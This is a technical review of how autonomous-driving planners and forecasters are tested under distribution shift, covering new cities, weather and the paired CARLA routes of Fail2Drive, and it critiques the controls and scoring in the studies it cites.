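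Neither figure reflects everyday driving, because Yandex deliberately picked more scenes in which its own forecasting system had made mistakes and more from places where its cars drove less often. The standard test also changes the city and the weather together. The scenes are labelled by city and weather, and Malinin and colleagues supply tools for splitting the data differently, so an evaluator can test each change separately. Dry scenes from Ann Arbor would test the change of city, and the snowy Moscow scenes, which the standard split leaves unused, would test the change of weather.

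*Shifts* also has a weather-forecasting part, where Malinin and colleagues ran the control that the driving studies lack. The original model trained on data from warmer climates between September and early April. Its temperature error was 1.60 degrees on similar data and 2.60 degrees on data from snowy and polar climates between May and July. They then trained new models with some of the missing data added and tested them on the same shifted data:

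- missing climates added: 2.62 degrees
- missing months added: 2.28 degrees
- both added: 2.15 degrees

Training on the missing conditions removed a little under half of the one-degree gap. Most of the rest presumably remains because that weather is harder to forecast even with suitable training data. The control also shows that the change of season mattered more than the change of climate. The same control would work for driving data, where retraining with some Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv scenes added would show how much of the 26% rise comes from unfamiliarity.

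### Whether models notice the shift

Researchers can also use re-splits to test whether disagreement within an ensemble reveals unfamiliar scenes, which Filos and colleagues couldn't test on nuScenes. Malinin and colleagues checked how often RIP's uncertainty was higher for a randomly chosen shifted scene than for a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 49% and 53%. They suggest that forecasts may be too uncertain in all scenes for the signal to stand out. *Forecasting the Past* uses a different signal for the same detection problem on this data.

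Sun and colleagues were similarly disappointed by an ensemble of five networks, which often predicted the same wrong path. They switched to the planning-based forecaster when the networks' forecasts disagreed. On the new exits, this gave an average error of 1.27 metres, worse than using the planning-based forecaster all the time. A classifier trained to recognise bad forecasts, such as paths leading off the road, reduced the error to 0.68 metres. These results are for forecasting, so RIP's warnings may still work better when it plans for its own car. But they test whether an ensemble recognises unfamiliar scenes more directly than the crash warnings in CARNOVEL do.

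### What a new split cannot add

An evaluator or publisher can split public data to measure distribution shift, but only within the range of what the cars recorded. The Waymo scenes come from six US cities, so no split of them can test driving on the left. Crashes are extremely rare in public datasets, so the riskiest scenes are mostly near misses and early braking. An evaluator also can't split by conditions that the dataset doesn't label. Navarro and colleagues note that datasets of recorded paths usually lack the weather and the time of day, so there may be no way to find and withhold the scenes with heavy rain.

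## Testing planners in cities they were not trained on

To find out how a planner copes with streets that its dataset lacks, an evaluator needs recordings from somewhere else. Canevaro and colleagues used a public dataset of traffic filmed by drones in Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen, Berlin and San Francisco. They converted it to run in the nuPlan simulator and tested five planners developed on nuPlan's own four cities. The tests are zero-shot, meaning that the planners get no further training in the new cities. (The other half of *Shift & Drift* disturbs the car's controls instead of changing the city.)

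### From drone recordings to simulator scenes

To convert the drone dataset, Canevaro and colleagues first extracted lane boundaries, centre lines and speed limits from its map files and rewrote them in nuPlan's format, so planners receive the same kind of map as in training.

They then cut the recordings into 18-second windows, each overlapping the next by 6 seconds. The first 3 seconds of each window give the planner its history, and the other 15 are for the test. Drone recordings have no self-driving car, so the planner takes over one of the recorded vehicles. Any vehicle except a truck qualified if it went faster than 1 metre per second at some point and its outline never overlapped with another road user's.

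Each qualifying vehicle in a window became a separate scene, so two scenes can show the same moment on the same street from different cars. The final set has 1,182 scenes, slightly more than Val14, but they come from only five locations. A planner's average score on them is therefore much weaker evidence about new cities in general than a reader might expect from the number of scenes.

To remove faulty conversions, the researchers replayed the human driver's path in the simulator and discarded scenes in which it caused a collision, left the drivable area or made too little progress. A person then inspected every remaining scene and corrected the route where necessary.

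### Scores in familiar and new cities

CaRL was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress, safety and comfort. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules. PlanTF and Diffusion Planner were trained by imitation, and PLUTO combines imitation with a layer of rules that refines its plans. The table gives closed-loop scores on a scale from 0 to 100, with other road users replaying their recorded movements.

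| Driver | Val14 | New cities | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human (replayed) | 96.4 | 90.7 | 6 |
| CaRL | 93.9 | 72.6 | 21 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 36.7 | 56 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 48.1 | 45 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 34.0 | 50 |

Canevaro and colleagues don't report how well the two rankings agree, but their scores are enough to calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If d is the difference between a planner's two ranks and n is the number of planners, the formula is:

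ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

CaRL stays first and PlanTF stays last. PLUTO falls from second to fourth, while PDM-Closed and Diffusion Planner each rise by one place. The squared rank changes add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

The planners' ranking therefore partly holds in the new cities, as it usually did for the image classifiers that Miller and colleagues tested. Five planners are too few to conclude much more. A random ordering would give a correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time (14 of the 120 possible orders).

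The size of the loss is much harder to predict from Val14 scores. CaRL and PLUTO were one point apart on Val14 but 36 points apart in the new cities.

### How the planners failed

Most of the lost points came from cars that hardly moved. nuPlan scores a run zero if the planner makes less than 20% of the human driver's progress. The table shows, in percent, how often each planner reached that threshold, how far it got on average, and how often it avoided causing a collision.

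| Planner | At least 20% of human progress | Average progress | No at-fault collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 91.4 | 83.3 | 89.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 66.7 | 50.2 | 89.3 |
| Diffusion Planner | 63.3 | 48.7 | 78.9 |
| PLUTO | 52.7 | 39.1 | 89.0 |
| PlanTF | 52.4 | 36.2 | 86.0 |

PLUTO scored zero for lack of progress in 47% of the new scenes. Its average of 92.9 on Val14 means it scored zero in at most about 7% of the scenes there, so lack of progress accounts for most of its 56-point loss.

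Canevaro and colleagues summarise the results differently, saying that imitation planners tend to fail dangerously and the rule-based planner cautiously, while CaRL gets worse only gradually. Their description of imitation planners fits Diffusion Planner, which caused a collision in about one scene in five. But PLUTO, another imitation planner, avoided collisions almost exactly as often as the rule-based PDM-Closed and made even less progress. PlanTF was somewhat less safe than PLUTO, but its main problem was also standing still.

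CaRL and PDM-Closed had the same share of collision-free runs, but PDM-Closed barely moved and so had few chances to hit anything. CaRL made 83% of the human driver's progress, which makes its collision figure the stronger result.

In one scene, a right turn through a crowd of pedestrians, Diffusion Planner and PDM-Closed drove on and collided, PLUTO and CaRL yielded, and PlanTF kept hesitating instead of moving forward. Elsewhere, Diffusion Planner froze on an empty road. Most planners got stuck behind parked vehicles because passing them required using the opposite lane, but CaRL used that lane to pass. All five planners failed in the densest crowds.

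### Why the reinforcement-learning planner held up

Canevaro and colleagues offer three possible reasons for CaRL's smaller loss. First, CaRL's rewards closely match nuPlan's score, and progress without collisions is a sensible aim in any city, whereas imitation teaches a planner to drive like people in particular places. Second, trial and error takes the car into positions that an expert would avoid, so the planner learns to recover from them. Third, CaRL trained with both replayed and reactive traffic, which exposed it to more kinds of behaviour.

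CaRL trained on a reward close to the scoring scheme, so its lead might shrink on a measure that the reward leaves out. Still, aiming at what the score measures isn't enough by itself, since PDM-Closed does that too and lost 45 points. The test included only one reinforcement-learning planner, so we can't tell which of the three reasons matters most, and Canevaro and colleagues leave the question open.

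### What changed besides the city

The human driver scored 90.7 under rules that the researchers had loosened for the new scenes. Under nuPlan's usual thresholds, the human scored about 65, mainly because the simulator counted safe manoeuvres as violations. The researchers therefore raised the distance a car may stray outside the drivable area from 0.3 to 3 metres, cut the minimum time to collision from 1 second to 0.5, and allowed harder braking and longer stretches of driving against traffic.

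Loosening the thresholds was reasonable, because a test that fails a third of competent human driving is a poor measure of planners. But the Val14 scores use the original thresholds, so the two columns of scores are on different scales. Looser thresholds can only raise the score of a given run, so the planners' scores would have dropped at least as much under the original ones. Rescoring the Val14 runs with the new thresholds would have put both columns on the same scale. The 3-metre allowance also lets some bad driving go unpenalized, because a car can be most of a lane's width off the road before it loses points.

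The overall score weights every scene equally, and Sindelfingen supplies 490 of the 1,182 scenes. The results there are odd.

| Driver | San Francisco | Berlin | Stuttgart | Munich | Sindelfingen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (replayed) | 94.0 | 85.0 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| CaRL | 86.5 | 73.3 | 72.7 | 57.6 | 73.5 |
| PDM-Closed | 77.8 | 54.6 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 27.2 |
| PLUTO | 59.5 | 62.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 | 11.9 |
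| Diffusion Planner | 36.8 | 26.6 | 31.6 | 21.5 | 49.2 |
| PlanTF | 40.3 | 44.1 | 40.6 | 29.2 | 28.8 |

Diffusion Planner had its best result in Sindelfingen, where PLUTO and PDM-Closed had their worst. Without that town, PLUTO's average rises to about 54 and PDM-Closed's to 63, while Diffusion Planner's falls to 29, the lowest of all. CaRL still leads with 72, but by 9 points instead of 24, and in Munich CaRL was only half a point ahead of PDM-Closed. In the paper's introduction, the largest drop in a new city is given as 76%, which matches Diffusion Planner in Munich, but PLUTO scored 87% lower in Sindelfingen than on Val14.

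Local driving habits are unlikely to explain most of the loss. San Francisco is an American city where traffic keeps right, as in three of nuPlan's four cities, yet Diffusion Planner and PlanTF scored only 37 and 40 there. Layout and crowding could still explain it, and Canevaro and colleagues leave separating them from driving habits to future work.

The traffic simulation also strongly affects the scores. Replayed pedestrians can't react, so a planner that reaches a crossing two seconds late can meet people who, in reality, would have noticed the car and waited. The benchmark has a second mode in which other vehicles react to the planner's car, though pedestrians presumably still follow their recordings. In that mode, PLUTO's score in the new cities rose from 36.7 to 63.0, while CaRL's fell slightly to 70.3. PLUTO scored higher than CaRL in Berlin and San Francisco. On Val14, PLUTO's scores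 in the two modes were less than a point apart, so the traffic model affected its score far more in the new scenes than in the familiar ones.

The rank correlation in the reactive mode, calculated the same way, is 0.8. The replayed human drive is no longer a useful upper bound in this mode. It scored only 71.6, because a recorded path can't respond to other vehicles that have stopped following their own recorded paths.

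### When the source of the data changes too

Unlike nuPlan's data, the recordings from all five new cities came from a drone. A drone records every pedestrian, including those that parked vans would hide from a car's sensors, so some of the extra crowding may come from the viewpoint rather than the city. The recordings also had only 12.5 frames per second, so Canevaro and colleagues filled in frames to reach nuPlan's 20. This could affect planners that rely on the recent motion of nearby vehicles. The human driver's high score shows that a car can get through the converted scenes, but that score comes from replaying the driver's path, which doesn't depend on the inputs a planner uses.

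In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) describe a case where a change of data source explained nearly the whole result. They tested a program that picks out unusual driving videos for people to review. The program learned from nuScenes to predict hidden parts of a clip, and gave high novelty scores to clips it predicted badly.

In one test of a program that scores driving clips for novelty, all the routine clips came from nuScenes and most of the unusual ones came from two other datasets, Waymo and BDD100K. The program's average precision, which measures how well a ranking puts the right clips first, was 0.89, against 0.50 for guessing. On nuScenes clips alone, it was 0.29, against 0.24 for guessing. The program had mostly learned to recognise the dataset. It gave a clip from another source a higher novelty score than a nuScenes clip about 96% of the time.

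The nuScenes test was small, with 83 clips of which 20 were unusual, and the study covers only one kind of program. Recognising the source of the data raised the score in that study, whereas an unfamiliar source could lower scores in *Shift & Drift*. In both cases, the problem is that the thing under study and the source of the data change together.

Pavuluri and colleagues recommend taking both routine and unusual clips from every dataset. For planners, the equivalent would be to convert drone recordings of Boston or Las Vegas in the same way and run the five planners on them. If the planners lost 30 points in cities they had trained on, the conversion would be the most likely cause.

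### Moving between cities within one dataset

Another way to keep the data source fixed is to train and test in different cities of the same dataset. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did this with nuPlan in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*. They trained one imitation planner on 3,200 scenes from Boston and another on 3,200 from Singapore, and kept 800 other scenes from each city for testing. A run succeeded if the car came close enough to its goal within the 9-second scene. Copies of the planner drove all the moving vehicles.

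In Singapore, the results were:

- planner trained in Boston: 42% success
- planner trained in Singapore: 55%
- recorded human driving, rounded to the moves available to the planners: 88%

The planner trained in Singapore is the control that *Shift & Drift* lacks. The Boston planner fell 46 points short of the human recordings, but the Singapore planner, tested in the city it had trained in, still fell 33 points short, so only 13 points are due to the change of city. A reader who saw only the 42% would have blamed the change of city for failures that come mostly from a weak planner with little training data. The gap could be much larger or smaller for a stronger planner.

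In one Boston scene, a car whose planner was trained in Singapore drifted left onto the wrong side of the road and hit an oncoming vehicle head-on. When the planner trained in Boston was tested in Singapore, its most common failure was leaving the road, which happened in 36% of all runs.

Wang and colleagues then trained the Boston planner further with reinforcement learning, using copies of it as the other traffic. Training on Singapore's map, without any data on human driving there, raised its success rate in Singapore to between 87% and 94%, depending on how they balanced success against realism. Training on Boston's map helped much less, so reinforcement learning doesn't by itself prepare a planner for every city. CaRL trained on nuPlan, which has more cities and includes both left-hand and right-hand traffic. That variety may partly explain why it held up.

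A planner trained in Singapore by reinforcement learning alone, with no human examples, reached nearly all its goals but moved less like a human driver. A score based only on safety and progress would not reflect that difference, which is a good reason to test planners like CaRL on a measure that isn't part of their reward.

Training in more cities can help even when they differ from the target. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) fine-tunes a planner on three nuPlan cities, using a small set of added parameters, and tests it on the fourth. When the fourth was Singapore, the planner's average sideways distance from the human path fell from 8.64 to 5.60 metres, even though traffic keeps left there and right in the other three cities. The test was open-loop. It also included no planner trained in Singapore, so we can't say how much of the remaining 5.60 metres is due to the city.

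### New streets that were easier

A new place can also be an easier one. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested a flow-matching planner in a simulator of Parma, Italy. This type of planner starts with a blank or random sequence of controls and turns it into a usable one through small learned steps. The planner received a bird's-eye image of the road, the traffic, the stop lines and its route, and learned from about 35 hours of simulated driving by a rule-based expert.

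The researchers divided 50 areas of the map into 40 for training and 10 for testing. The test areas were highway sections and unfamiliar urban streets, and the other vehicles reacted to the planner's car. In closed-loop tests, the planner did slightly better in the new areas:

| Measure | Training areas | New areas |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 3.75% | 2.75% |
| Runs entirely on the drivable area | 93.75% | 98% |
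| Average share of route completed | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Ceresini and colleagues explain that highways have fewer tight turns and difficult junctions, which is surely right. But they also conclude that the planner "generalizes reliably" to unfamiliar conditions, and the comparison alone can't support that. The easier driving may have hidden a drop in performance caused by unfamiliarity. Their videos suggest there was such a drop, since the car had more trouble staying in the centre of its lane at highway speeds. The researchers could have measured it by training a second planner with highway driving included and testing both on the same highways. Separate scores for the new urban streets would also have helped, because those streets are more comparable with the training areas.

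The collision rates are also too close to rank the two sets of areas. The paper gives 100 test runs in the new areas, so the difference amounts to about one collision. In fact, 2.75% of 100 isn't a whole number of runs, so either the number of runs or the rate must be wrong. (Eleven collisions in 400 runs would fit.)

### Camera-based planners

The planners above get a description of the road and the traffic from a map and a simulator. Planners that work from camera images also have to handle unfamiliar buildings, road markings and light.

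In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues trained the camera-based planner LAW on only the Boston scenes of nuScenes. In open-loop tests, its average path error was 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore, nearly ten times as large. When they trained it on the Singapore scenes and tested it in Boston, the error grew by only 28%.

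An error of 5.86 metres is suspiciously large. Li and colleagues found that keeping the car straight at its current speed gives an error of 0.83 metres on the nuScenes validation scenes, which include both cities. A planner with seven times that error has probably failed for some reason beyond the unfamiliarity of Singapore's streets. Naeinian and colleagues did each training run only once, so a second run might give a very different figure. A later version of the abstract of *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* omits the ratio and describes the loss as "severe".

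The study found a much smaller gap between the two cities when the part of the planner that processes images had first learned from unlabelled nuScenes pictures. The error in Singapore was then only 1.2 times the error in Boston. But nuScenes includes pictures of Singapore, so unless the researchers removed them, the planner had already seen the city, though without any examples of how to drive there.

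Ratios like these can also mislead when a planner performs poorly in the city it was trained on. One version of LAW had an error of 2.38 metres in Boston. If its error in Singapore were 5.86 metres, the same as for the version with the ratio of nearly ten, its ratio would be only 2.5 and it would appear far more robust.

Naeinian and colleagues repeated the test on NAVSIM, training planners on one of its four cities and testing them on the other three. A standard planner with cameras and lidar scored an average of 56.8 in the other cities when trained in Boston and 48.9 when trained in Singapore. But Boston has about twice as many hours of training data as Singapore, and the two averages cover different test cities, so the 8-point difference can't be attributed to Singapore's left-hand traffic alone.

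Planners can also recover much of the loss with some training in the new city. *RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that compares each new scene with a learned set of typical ones and uses the match to predict a path and its uncertainty. Slides for *RoCA* (2026) report that a Boston-trained version of SparseDrive had an error of 0.55 metres in Singapore after ordinary fine-tuning there and 0.49 metres with the new method. These figures measure adaptation, because the planner had learned from human driving in Singapore before the test.

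Testing a planner on a new dataset doesn't always mean testing it in a new city. *SV-WAM* (2026) trains planners only on NAVSIM, then tests them on nuScenes without further training, and presents this as a zero-shot test. But NAVSIM already contains driving from Boston and Singapore, the only two cities in nuScenes. The test can show how well a planner handles different cameras and recordings, but not how well it drives in a city it wasn't trained on.

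## Paired simulator routes with and without a new element

Moving a planner to a new city changes many things at once. In a simulator, an evaluator can run the planner on the same street twice, adding one unfamiliar object the second time, and compare how it drives. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this for 100 short routes in CARLA.

### Tests that repeat the training scenarios

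Bench2Drive, the closed-loop CARLA test with 220 routes, covers 44 types of scenario in 12 towns, according to Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*. Each route contains one hazard, such as a construction site or a crossing pedestrian. The success rate is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in time without a traffic violation. The driving score gives partial credit:

driving score = average over routes of (percentage completed × p₁ × p₂ × …)

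Each p is the penalty factor for one infraction and is at most 1. A car that finishes a route with one infraction penalised at 0.6 scores 60, but the run doesn't count as a success.

Gerstenecker and colleagues object that planners usually train on the same types of scenario that CARLA benchmarks test, with the same objects in the same arrangements. The test routes are new, so the evaluation is out-of-sample, but the construction site on them has the same warning sign and cones that the planner encountered many times in training. A planner can therefore pass the test by memorising what a CARLA construction site looks like. Filos and colleagues made a similar complaint about earlier CARLA tests when they built CARNOVEL, but they had no matching score on familiar roads.

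### How the pairs work

Fail2Drive has 200 routes in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same road, starting points, traffic and destination. The ordinary route uses only standard CARLA content, and the altered one adds or changes one element. The routes average 219 metres and are all in CARLA's Town 13, a map of 100 square kilometres with residential, industrial and rural areas. Developers may not train on the routes, the scenario definitions or the new objects.

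The new elements belong to 17 classes in four groups:

| Group | Classes | Example of an altered route | Its ordinary twin | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractions | 5 | Construction site beside the road | Same road without the site | Drive on as normal |
| Obstacles to avoid | 3 | Car parked at an odd angle | Car parked in CARLA's usual position | Steer around it |
| Reasons to slow or stop | 5 | Animal crossing the road | Pedestrian crossing the road | Brake |
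| New behaviour | 4 | Lorry blocking the whole road | Same road with nothing in the way | Stop and wait |

Gerstenecker and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the driving score (DS) and success rate (SR), 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR), which lies closer to the lower of the two. They report the generalization gap as a percentage of the ordinary score, so a fall from 80 to 60 is a gap of 25%.

### Scores on ordinary and altered routes

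The researchers tested seven learned planners, running each one three times per route. TCP and SimLingo use one front camera, while UniAD, HiP-AD and Orion use six cameras. SimLingo and Orion are built on language models. TransFuser++ uses a camera and lidar. PlanT 2.0, which the same researchers built, needs no sensors because the simulator gives it the exact position of every nearby object. The last row shows results for a rule-based expert that also reads the simulator's state.

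| Planner | Bench2Drive driving score | Success, ordinary (%) | Success, altered (%) | Combined, ordinary | Combined, altered | Change in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 59.9 | 39.1 | 31.4 | 30.3 | 27.5 | −9.1% |
| UniAD | 45.8 | 36.3 | 27.6 | 41.2 | 33.9 | −17.6% |
| Orion | 77.8 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 48.5 | −7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7 | 56.7 | 72.4 | 61.5 | −15.1% |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3 | 55.0 | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
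| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 80.8 | 67.5 | −16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 92.4 | 85.0 | 58.0 | 86.4 | 64.8 | −25.0% |
| Rule-based expert | 97.0 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 94.6 | −1.7% |

SimLingo completed 79.3% of the ordinary routes and 55.0% of the altered ones, a drop of 24.3 points, or 30.6% in relative terms. Averaged over the seven learned planners, success fell by 22.8% and the combined score by 16.3%. The average drop in success was 15.0 points, calculated from the table.

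The planners' ranking was more stable than their scores. On the combined score, PlanT 2.0 fell from first to second, SimLingo fell from second to third, and TransFuser++ rose from third to first. The squared rank changes sum to 6, so Spearman's rank correlation, calculated here from the published scores, is 1 − 36/336, or about 0.9.

Most of that agreement comes from Orion, UniAD and TCP, which were far behind on both kinds of route. Among the other four planners, the correlation is only 0.4 on the combined score and zero on the success rate. A developer could therefore use the ordinary routes to rule out a weak planner but not to choose among the strong ones. The Bench2Drive driving scores are an even poorer guide to the altered routes, where their correlation with the combined score is 0.7.

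### Blocked roads, missing signs and people in the lane

Gerstenecker and colleagues found that, for the four planners that scored above 70 on the ordinary routes, the combined score fell on average by 53.6% where the car needed a new behaviour, by 33.6% where it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 7.2% where it only had to slow or stop. Distractions lowered the score by about 4%.

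Some altered routes have lorries, vans or hay bales across the whole road. The car should stop and wait until the simulator removes the obstacle after 60 seconds. PlanT 2.0's combined score dropped by 69.5% on these routes, although it had the obstacle's exact position. TransFuser++'s score dropped by 26.7%, and in one run it detected the vehicle in its path but still planned to drive at full speed. All four planners scored zero when a large wall blocked the road. Most of the walls showed a picture of a road, and SimLingo adjusted its path to follow one of the pictured roads.

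In another set of scenes, a group of pedestrians walks along the lane ahead of the car. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 without the pedestrians to 19.7 with them, and it hit them in 87% of runs. Its written descriptions of its own driving often mentioned following a car or cyclist that wasn't there. Evidently, SimLingo's learned ability to follow vehicles didn't extend to people on foot.

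In the construction scenes, the two planners relied on different objects. TransFuser++ scored 33.2 on the standard construction site and zero when the researchers removed the main warning sign. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones, and its score dropped from 100 to zero when only the sign was left. The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, an average of about six per class, so the result for a single variation like this may come from only one or two streets.

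The planners coped much better with new reasons to brake. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ tended to recognise deer and zebras, whose upright legs look somewhat like a pedestrian's, but often missed pigs and crocodiles. Stickers or snow on stop signs affected only SimLingo, whose rate of stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33%. Even then, it usually detected the sign and stopped, but too far from the line for the simulator to count the stop.

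### How planners learn these shortcuts

In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) had already found the dependence on cones by editing single moments of driving. The planner receives a list of objects, so they could move or delete one and see how the planned path changed. When they moved a construction site to the opposite lane, the planner still planned to swerve as if the site were in its own lane. When they deleted the cones, it planned to drive straight into the warning sign.

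Another experiment rotated PlanT 2.0's own car in front of an obstacle while traffic approached in the other lane. At small angles the model planned to wait, but at about 10 to 15 degrees it abruptly switched to planning to drive on. The expert that supplied its training data passed obstacles only when the other lane was clear, and the data contained only successful drives, so a turned car in those recordings always meant that it was safe to go.

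These edits were open-loop, so they left some doubt about whether the shortcuts would cause crashes. Fail2Drive settles this for the construction scenes with closed-loop routes, on which PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre around a construction site beside its lane. It did the same around a mailbox on the centre line, although it had plenty of room to pass.

### Whether the altered routes can be solved

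If every planner fails a route, the route may be impossible. The rule-based expert scored 94.6 on the altered routes and completed 95.3% of them, so nearly all can be driven safely. Anyone who adds a route can check it with the expert before testing other planners.

The expert's drop was only 1.7%, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios, and it reads the state of the world directly from the simulator. The small drop therefore isn't evidence that rule-based planners generalise better. It shows that a car can get through with accurate information about what is ahead, but not that cameras provide enough information. This limitation matters most for the wall with a road printed on it, which might briefly fool a human driver too. It matters less for PlanT 2.0, which failed on blocked roads despite getting similar information to the expert.

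### What differs between the two routes in a pair

Both routes in a pair have the same place and traffic, which rules out many of the explanations that complicate tests in new cities. But the altered route can be harder as well as less familiar. Replacing a pedestrian with a deer leaves the task much the same. In all four classes of new behaviour, however, the ordinary route has no hazard, so the 53.6% drop is the difference between a road where the car must stop or give way and one where it needn't. A planner that had trained on blocked roads would probably still show some of that drop.

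The researchers could have measured how much by using the control that *Shifts* used for weather forecasts. Their expert can generate demonstrations of the new scenes, so they could have trained a planner on some blocked roads and tested it on others. They report no such experiment.

Some altered routes may be easier than the routes they are paired with. In the obstacle group, UniAD's combined score rose by 84% and Orion's by 48%, which works out to a rise from about 7 to 13 for UniAD and from about 23 to 34 for Orion. UniAD's change is small enough to be noise, but Orion gained 11 points, and unfamiliarity is unlikely to have helped it. A car parked at an odd angle may need a smaller swerve than CARLA's standard parked car. If so, the 33.6% drop for the four stronger planners could understate the effect of unfamiliar obstacles.

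Fail2Drive's ordinary routes may already contain a shift for TCP and Orion. TCP's driving score was 59.9 on Bench2Drive but 24.7 on the ordinary routes, and Orion's fell from 77.8 to 53.0, while SimLingo and TransFuser++ lost less than three points. Compared with the Bench2Drive success rates that Ling and colleagues list, those of SimLingo and TransFuser++ were 11 or 12 points higher on the ordinary routes, and Orion's was slightly lower. If the ordinary routes do contain a shift for TCP and Orion, their small gaps between paired routes measure only the extra effect of the new element.

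PlanT 2.0 had the opposite advantage, since almost 40% of its training data came from Town 13. When the researchers retrained it without that town, its driving score, adjusted for long routes, fell from 28.6 to 13.4 on CARLA's long validation routes there, though they note that the remaining data were also less varied. Training on Town 13 may account for some of PlanT 2.0's lead on the ordinary routes, but it can't explain the model's failures on the altered ones.

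The driving score can be misleading when the road is blocked. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a CARLA scene run with gaps of different widths through an obstruction. In one run with the gap fully closed, the planner TFv6 stopped and scored 39.1, while another planner, BridgeDrive, touched the obstruction as it pushed past and scored 54.5. The success rate avoids this problem because any collision makes the run a failure. Varying the width also shows how narrow a gap must be before a planner fails, which a single altered copy of the route can't do.

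### Real roads and pretrained models

Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads, and they don't claim that their results carry over directly. Even the necessity is doubtful, since a planner trained on real images could fail in CARLA simply because the graphics look artificial. CARLA also has much less variety than real streets. A planner that has driven past hundreds of different roadworks has less reason to rely on one particular sign, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often a real car would make the same mistake. But the same kind of shortcut can arise from any dataset in which a hazard always looks the same.

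Pretraining makes it harder to say what is new to a planner. Fail2Drive's rules allow developers to start from models trained on internet images and text, because tracing all of a model's training data is impractical. A planner's training data may therefore include thousands of pictures of deer, though none in CARLA. This would tend to make the gap smaller than for unfamiliar objects. Pretraining doesn't seem to have helped SimLingo much, since its combined score fell by more than that of any other planner except PlanT 2.0.

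### Hand-made scenes in the nuPlan simulator

Another approach is to add new elements to recordings of real driving. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, used nuPlan for this. Before building anything, they checked whether the standard Val14 test already contained suitable scenes by examining the 51 in which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored below 60:

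- 20 were simulation faults, such as a car that started off the road
- 8 contained unrealistically dangerous driving by simulated vehicles
- 13 were basic mistakes, such as getting stuck at a stop line
- 6 were collisions with replayed pedestrians
- 4 were collisions at merges, which the researchers traced to a weakness in the simulated traffic

None of them required an interactive lane change. Searching a standard test for low scores turned up mostly simulation flaws and very few of the rare situations the researchers wanted.

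They built a benchmark of those situations, called interPlan. It has 80 scenes, ten for each of eight types: construction sites, accidents, jaywalkers, parked cars to edge around, parked cars to pass using the oncoming lane, and lane changes in light, medium and heavy traffic. None of the planners trained on these scenes.

| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 42 |
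| IDM | Rules | 77 | 31 |
| IDM + MOBIL | Rules | 75 | 31 |
| GameFormer | Learned | 75 | 11 |
| DTPP | Learned | 73 | 25 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 10 |
| PDM-Open | Learned | 54 | 25 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 50 | 4 |

PDM-Closed had a near-perfect score on Val14 but couldn't pass any of the accident sites and scored only 18 at construction sites. It scored highest, 74, at edging around parked cars, because it can shift sideways within its lane. The planners' ranking again changed less than their scores, with a rank correlation of about 0.8.

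A score of 42 may still overstate PDM-Closed's ability. By design, it can't change lanes, so it didn't reach the goal lane in any of the 30 lane-change scenes. It still scored 62 in those scenes because it drove safely and comfortably in the wrong lane. Its average over the other five scene types is 30. A developer could have predicted these failures from the planner's design. It is more surprising that a planner unable to change lanes scored 92 on Val14.

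interPlan shows less clearly than Fail2Drive how much of a drop comes from the new element. Its scenes have no ordinary twins, so the comparison is with an average over different Val14 scenes. The scoring changes too, with marks for completing lane changes and a score of zero for getting stuck behind an obstacle. Hallgarten and colleagues could have run each original nuPlan scene under the new scoring and compared it with the edited version. They also report no human or expert score to show that all 80 scenes can be solved.

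PDM-Closed scored 42 alone and 53 when a language model chose manoeuvres, such as merging or overtaking, and PDM-Closed planned the path. The best result came from the smallest of the three language models tested, while GPT-3.5 scored 40, slightly worse than PDM-Closed alone.

### Newer planners and repeated use of the test

Scores on Fail2Drive have risen since its release. *AutoAgent0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists BridgeDrive at 95.0% success on the ordinary routes and 75.0% on the altered ones, and TFv6 at 93.3% and 70.7%. Both beat all seven of the original planners on the altered routes, but they dropped by 20 and 23 points, more than the original planners' average of 15. With these and three other recent planners added, the rank correlation for the combined score is still about 0.9.

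Liu and colleagues narrowed the gap by adding a system that checks each plan before the car follows it. If the plan looks unsafe, a vision-language model picks a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, reversing or going around. The system raised BridgeDrive's success rate on the altered routes from 75.0% to 85.3% and barely changed it on the ordinary ones. The researchers calibrated the system on some Fail2Drive routes. On the 80 pairs they didn't use for calibration, it raised the success rate of a weaker planner, SparseDriveV2, from 52.5% to 85.0% on the altered routes, so familiarity with the calibration routes can't explain the whole improvement.

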